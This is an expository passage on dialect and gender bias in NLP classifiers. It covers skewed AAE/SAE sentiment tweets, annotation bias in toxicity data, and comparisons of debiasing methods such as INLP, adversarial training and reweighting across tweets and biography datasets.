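The skewed tweets support the causal claim that tying dialect to sentiment in the training data makes a classifier treat the dialects differently. Most objections to the artificial skew concern two further claims: that classifiers in everyday use treat people unfairly for the same reason, and that a repair that works on the tweets will also work on those classifiers.

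### Uneven proportions and biased labels

The standard design has two dialects and two sentiments, with the sentiment proportions in one dialect reversed in the other. Natural data is rarely so symmetrical: in LabHC's version of the tweets, only 5% are in AAE and 69% are happy. Researchers can imitate uneven proportions by resampling, but biased labels are harder to imitate because a skew changes which tweets are in the training set without changing their labels. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, the skew creates a prevalence disparity but no annotation disparity.

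Annotation disparities are well documented in data for toxic language classifiers, which flag rude or hateful posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or by self-identified African Americans. Annotators who were told that a tweet was in AAE were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the original labels probably came from misreading the dialect.

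Balancing the cells can't correct such labels. Suppose annotators label 1,000 tweets in each dialect, and 300 in each are toxic. They recognise all the toxic tweets, but they also mark 20% of the harmless AAE tweets (140) and 5% of the harmless SAE tweets (35) as toxic. As a result, 32% of the AAE tweets labelled toxic are harmless, compared with 10% of the SAE tweets labelled toxic. Giving every cell the same weight leaves these percentages unchanged, so the classifier still learns to flag harmless AAE tweets. If the same annotators labelled the test set, their errors would count as correct answers.

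*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares several debiasing methods on 86,000 human-labelled tweets. One method trains the classifier alongside a second model that receives only dialect scores, which encourages the classifier to rely on other evidence. The others keep a third of the training data. AFLite discards tweets whose labels simple classifiers can easily predict, and another method sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard groups by how a classifier's confidence changes during training.

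The researchers also tried changing the labels. They took AAE tweets labeled toxic, used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in white-aligned English, and changed a label to non-toxic if a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average.

| Training data or method | Correlation between AAE and toxic labels | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged | African American users' tweets flagged |
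|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Second model with dialect scores | 0.41 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| AFLite third | 0.36 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.30 | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Hard third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Easy third | 0.53 | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

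The last two columns use tweets by people who reported their own race in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey. Nobody had rated these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

The original correlation of 0.41 is about what a skew of 0.7 produces in the sentiment data, so the planted correlations are not unrealistically large. Harmless AAE tweets also tend to be flagged more often as the correlation rises, from 13.7% in the hard third to 19.5% in the easy third. This resembles the tweet experiments, although the filtering also changes how difficult the training examples are.

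Relabelling led to the fewest false alarms on AAE, even though three of the other training sets had a similar or lower correlation. It also narrowed the difference between the two groups of users the most, from 5.4 to 3.7 points, while the hard third left it at 5.3. Label accuracy therefore seems to matter separately from the correlation, and a design that treats every label as correct can't measure that effect. Zhou and colleagues didn't test reweighting by cell or INLP (iterative nullspace projection), so their results don't show how well those methods would work on toxicity data.

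Missing data is another source of bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five collections of tweets that researchers had gathered at least partly by searching for offensive terms. One racial term, which African Americans often use without hostility, appeared in about 2.25% of tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 0.15% of tweets by those who mostly wrote in SAE. A search for that term will find many AAE tweets but miss ordinary ones without it.

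A keyword search can tie AAE to toxicity much as a planted skew ties it to happiness. But in the sentiment experiments, researchers leave out tweets at random within each cell, so the happy SAE tweets that remain are typical of happy SAE tweets in general. A keyword search leaves out particular kinds of tweet, so the harmless AAE tweets it finds aren't typical, and giving them extra weight won't change that.

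### The direction of the skew

The standard training set links AAE to happy tweets, whereas documented errors mostly link it to negative labels. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets and applied it to tweets from the Blodgett corpus. The classifier trained on one dataset labelled 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets and 6.5% of the SAE users' tweets offensive. Another labelled 17.8% of the AAE users' tweets and 8.0% of the SAE users' tweets abusive. Of 11 comparisons involving negative categories such as hate or harassment, nine showed a higher rate for AAE users.

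These tweets had no toxicity labels, so part of the difference could reflect what people wrote. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word, the differences usually shrank but did not disappear.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* tested emotion classifiers on 875 human-labeled tweets sent from Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014, about half of them with many features of African American English (AAE). Three African American annotators who speak AAE determined the labels for the tweets with many AAE features, and the full group of 12 annotators shared the rest. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often on AAE, and it missed joy four times as often.

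Three people can't represent all AAE speakers, and using different annotators for the two kinds of tweet could itself create a difference in error rates. However, the AAE speakers generally reported more anger than the other annotators, which should have reduced false alarms on AAE. The models' answers on joy, anger and disgust also agreed more with the labels from annotators who didn't speak AAE. Both the models' answers and those annotators' labels were more closely associated with features of AAE that involve profanity.

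The direction of the skew hardly matters for the causal claim. A skew of 0.2 is as strong as one of 0.8. Real classifiers respond less symmetrically, however, because those built on DeepMoji already tend to label AAE tweets happy.

The emotion study found the opposite tendency. One possible reason is that DeepMoji learned from emoji that people chose for their own tweets, while emotion classifiers often learn from other readers' judgements. Sadness is also a poor substitute for anger, since a cheerful tweet full of swearing might look angry to an outsider but not sad. To imitate the documented bias, an experiment would need to tie AAE to anger or toxicity, preferably with labels from AAE speakers.

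### Other proportions and other tasks

Even if the skew is realistic enough to reveal bias, the best repair may depend on details of the data that the standard experiment holds fixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* is the most thorough test of this. Han and colleagues compared an uncorrected classifier with eight repairs while varying the training data by a single number, α. If P(y, z) is the original share of examples with label y and protected attribute z, and Q(y, z) is the share in a balanced version, then the new share is

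P′(y, z) = (1 − α)P(y, z) + αQ(y, z)

At α = 0 the data is unchanged, at α = 1 it is balanced, and above 1 the original bias is reversed. If the formula gives a negative share, the researchers set it to zero and rescale the other shares.

They used two balanced versions of the data. *Conditional balance* equalises the groups within each label but keeps the labels' original frequencies, and *joint balance* makes every cell the same size. If 90% of nurses in the original data are women, conditional balance changes that share to 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. On the standard tweets, where happy and sad are already equally common, the two versions are identical and the formula reduces to a skew of 0.8 − 0.3α.

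For the tweets, Han and colleagues varied the skew and the share of happy tweets separately, always testing on the same balanced 8,000 tweets.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Skew, 0.2 to 0.8 | 50% happy | Only the uncorrected classifier and INLP changed much |
| Share of happy tweets, 20% to 80% | Skew of 0.5 | Accuracy changed for most methods, but fairness changed little |
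| Skew, 0.1 to 0.9 | 90% happy | Fairness was stable for downsampling, reweighting and one loss penalty, but not for the other methods |
| Share of happy tweets, 10% to 90% | Skew of 0.9 | Reweighting and the same loss penalty were the most accurate |

The loss penalty discourages any difference between a cell's average loss and the overall loss, so it addresses imbalance in both dialect and sentiment. Reweighting by cell also addresses both.

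The results in the second row partly address the complaint that the standard data is too tidy. Changing the share of happy tweets had little effect on fairness when dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, but the two kinds of imbalance matter more in combination. With 90% happy tweets and a skew of 0.9, sad AAE tweets make up only 1% of the training data. Adversaries that looked robust on the standard tweets became less robust under such conditions. Han and colleagues suggest that an adversary trained on imbalanced data learns a biased estimate of the protected attribute, so training the encoder against it helps less.

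The second task was predicting one of 28 occupations from an online biography, with gender as the protected attribute. Moving from the original data towards joint balance made the classifiers fairer but didn't raise overall accuracy, because the test set kept its natural proportions. Moving past balance made the uncorrected classifier much less fair and lowered accuracy. FairBatch, which adjusts how often training samples each group, stopped working at α = 1.75 because some groups had almost no examples left. When Han and colleagues changed only the gender balance within occupations, adversarial training did best. It doesn't use the main label, so its task was no harder with 28 occupations than with two sentiments.

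In the third task, a model predicted how positive a Facebook post was on a scale from 1 to 9, and the protected attribute was the author's gender. The dataset had only 2,883 posts. Several repairs need categories, so for those the researchers sorted the ratings into four groups of equal size. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and bias by how much this correlation differed between men and women. INLP did best on both, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.70 and reducing the difference from 0.15 to 0.11. Han and colleagues suspect that more complex methods overfitted such a small dataset. In a companion task on emotional arousal, downsampling left so few posts that the predictions had no correlation with the ratings.

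INLP was among the weakest debiasing methods on the tweets and the best on the Facebook posts. Han and colleagues concluded that there is "no single best model" and that researchers can't judge how well a method works in general from the standard datasets alone.

### Tweets and biographies

The biographies are a useful check because nobody introduced their link between gender and occupation artificially. In the training data, 91% of nurses and 15% of surgeons are women. The next table shows results from *Balancing out Bias* for both datasets, with accuracy in percent and the combined gap in true positive rate (TPR) in points.

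| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 71.6 | about 41 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 33.8 | 70.5 | 6.7 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 22.2 | 81.1 | 12.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 81.1 | 12.6 |
| Balanced training | 74.0 | 21.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 |

(The paper gives 31.0 for the uncorrected gap on the tweets, which is probably an error, as explained earlier.)

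Balanced training narrowed the gap in both cases, but accuracy rose by 2.4 points on the tweets and fell by 2.9 on the biographies. As with the gated model, one likely reason is the test sets, because using the protected attribute raises accuracy on the biographies but not on the balanced tweets.

The two datasets also differ in how much training data is lost to balancing. For the tweets, balanced training here means reweighting, which keeps every example. For the biographies, Han and colleagues used downsampling, which left 37,000 of 257,000. It seems to have left so few because of one occupation, dietitian. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so keeping equal numbers of men and women leaves 366, or 14%. Keeping the occupations in their original proportions then means cutting all the others to 14% as well, which gives about 37,000 biographies.

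Reweighting the biographies to balance them kept all 257,000, but accuracy fell further than with downsampling, to 75.7%, and the gap was 13.9 points instead of 9.7. The loss of data therefore can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy. On the tweets, reweighting had been slightly better than downsampling on both measures, so the tweet results didn't even predict which balancing method would work better on the biographies.

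INLP left the largest gap of any repair on the tweets and the smallest on the biographies, where it lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. In the original INLP experiments on biographies, which used representations from the language model BERT, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Deleting names and pronouns had reduced this correlation much less in the earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues.

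A newer comparison suggests that methods' rankings on the tweets only partly carry over to the biographies. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) lists results on both datasets for 14 classifiers, including an uncorrected one. Ranking the 14 by TPR gap on each dataset gives a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The gated model with balanced training and a fixed encoder came ninth on the tweets and first on the biographies. The version of the Con method that aims at demographic parity cut the gap on the tweets from 38.8 to 11.9 points but did not reduce it on the biographies, where the gap was 15.7 points compared with 14.9 for the uncorrected classifier.

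The coefficient is only a rough guide, because several of the 14 repairs are variants of one another and many of the figures come from earlier papers. Someone who chose a repair for the biographies by its results on the tweets would do better than chance, but could easily pick one that doesn't help.

### Balanced data as an ideal

Using a balanced test set means assuming that dialect and sentiment should be unrelated. This is nearly true of the tweets, where the correlation between the two is only −0.03 in LabHC's natural version. In hiring, nobody can observe how many women would be suited to managerial posts in a world without discrimination, so a test set with equal numbers reflects a judgement about fairness that may be reasonable but that an experiment can't confirm.

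Balanced development data raises a more practical problem because researchers use it to choose between settings. For *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues tried up to 60 settings per search for some methods and chose between them by a combined accuracy and fairness score on 8,000 balanced tweets. The gap was 9.6 points with one adversary and 13.8 with reweighting, which has no settings of its own to tune, whereas the two methods had been almost level in *Balancing out Bias*. INLP's gap also fell, from 33.8 to 18.0 points. Methods can therefore rank differently even on the same tweets. More than the tuning changed between the two papers, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that INLP and diverse adversaries do better with a larger tuning budget.

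Choosing by accuracy alone on skewed development data would favor the newer paper's uncorrected classifier over the one trained against one adversary, although the uncorrected classifier is less accurate on balanced tweets and has four times the gap. On data with a skew of 0.8, the uncorrected classifier would score about 84% and the other about 78%. These estimates use the formula for matched test sets, with the combined gap in place of the average gap.

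Researchers can partly answer this objection if the skewed development data has dialect labels. They can calculate the success rate in each of the four cells and average the rates to estimate accuracy on balanced data. They can calculate the TPR gaps in the same way. The estimates would be noisier, because the misaligned cells would be smaller, but still usable. The problem is much more serious when nobody has labelled the protected attribute or when a cell is empty, as with the biographies of male professors and female nurses.

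### Correlations that balancing leaves

Balancing dialect and sentiment removes one known correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing can remove every spurious correlation without also removing what a classifier needs to learn. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
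| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts sentiment. A classifier can still get every answer right by memorising pairs of words. It would then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is equally common with both labels, then so is each complete text, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

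Schwartz and Stanovsky also think removing all such correlations would be undesirable. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer models that recognise when the context is insufficient and either decline to answer or ask the user.

This is a strong argument against the possibility of a perfectly balanced dataset, but a weaker one against balancing dialect, because fairness researchers want to stop just one trait from affecting the answers and can do so without removing the link between "amazing" and happiness. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves say in a footnote that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and so help models generalise.

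The argument does apply to other traits that accompany dialect. Even with the four cells balanced, topic and neighbourhood may still predict sentiment within each dialect. Balancing more traits soon becomes impractical. Ten traits with two values each, combined with two sentiments, would divide the data into 2,048 cells. A training set of 100,000 tweets would then average about 49 per cell, and many cells would probably be empty.

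### Why researchers still plant the skew

The main advantage of a planted skew is that the researchers know what they changed. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between control and relevance to the real world. Template sentences allow precise control but lack the variety of ordinary language. Natural text has that variety but may already contain social biases, so it is hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or the data. The skewed tweets fall between the two, because people wrote the texts and researchers chose the proportions.

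Researchers can also measure the effect at several levels of skew, which gives much stronger evidence of cause than the correlation across occupations in the biographies. Experiments run faster on the tweets too. Han and colleagues trained an uncorrected classifier on them in less than a minute, compared with 16 minutes on the biographies. Researchers can therefore test many repairs on the tweets and reject early any that leave a large gap, because a method that fails when the bias is simple, known and fully labelled can't be a general cure.

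But someone who had seen only INLP's gap of 33.8 points on the tweets might have discarded a method that halved the gap on biographies. A poor result on the tweets is evidence that a method does not work everywhere, but much weaker evidence against using it on other data. A good result is also limited, because it does not show how the method handles wrong labels or missing kinds of text.

Evidence about a system in use has to come from that system's own data and from labels that its original annotators didn't produce. Researchers can still intervene, as they do with the tweets, by changing one suspected cause, retraining and measuring the errors again. Zhou and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing 954 toxicity labels. They call it a proof of concept and warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, partly because its training data probably included few varieties of AAE.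 They recommend pairs of AAE and white-aligned tweets written by people, and toxicity labels from AAE speakers or experts.
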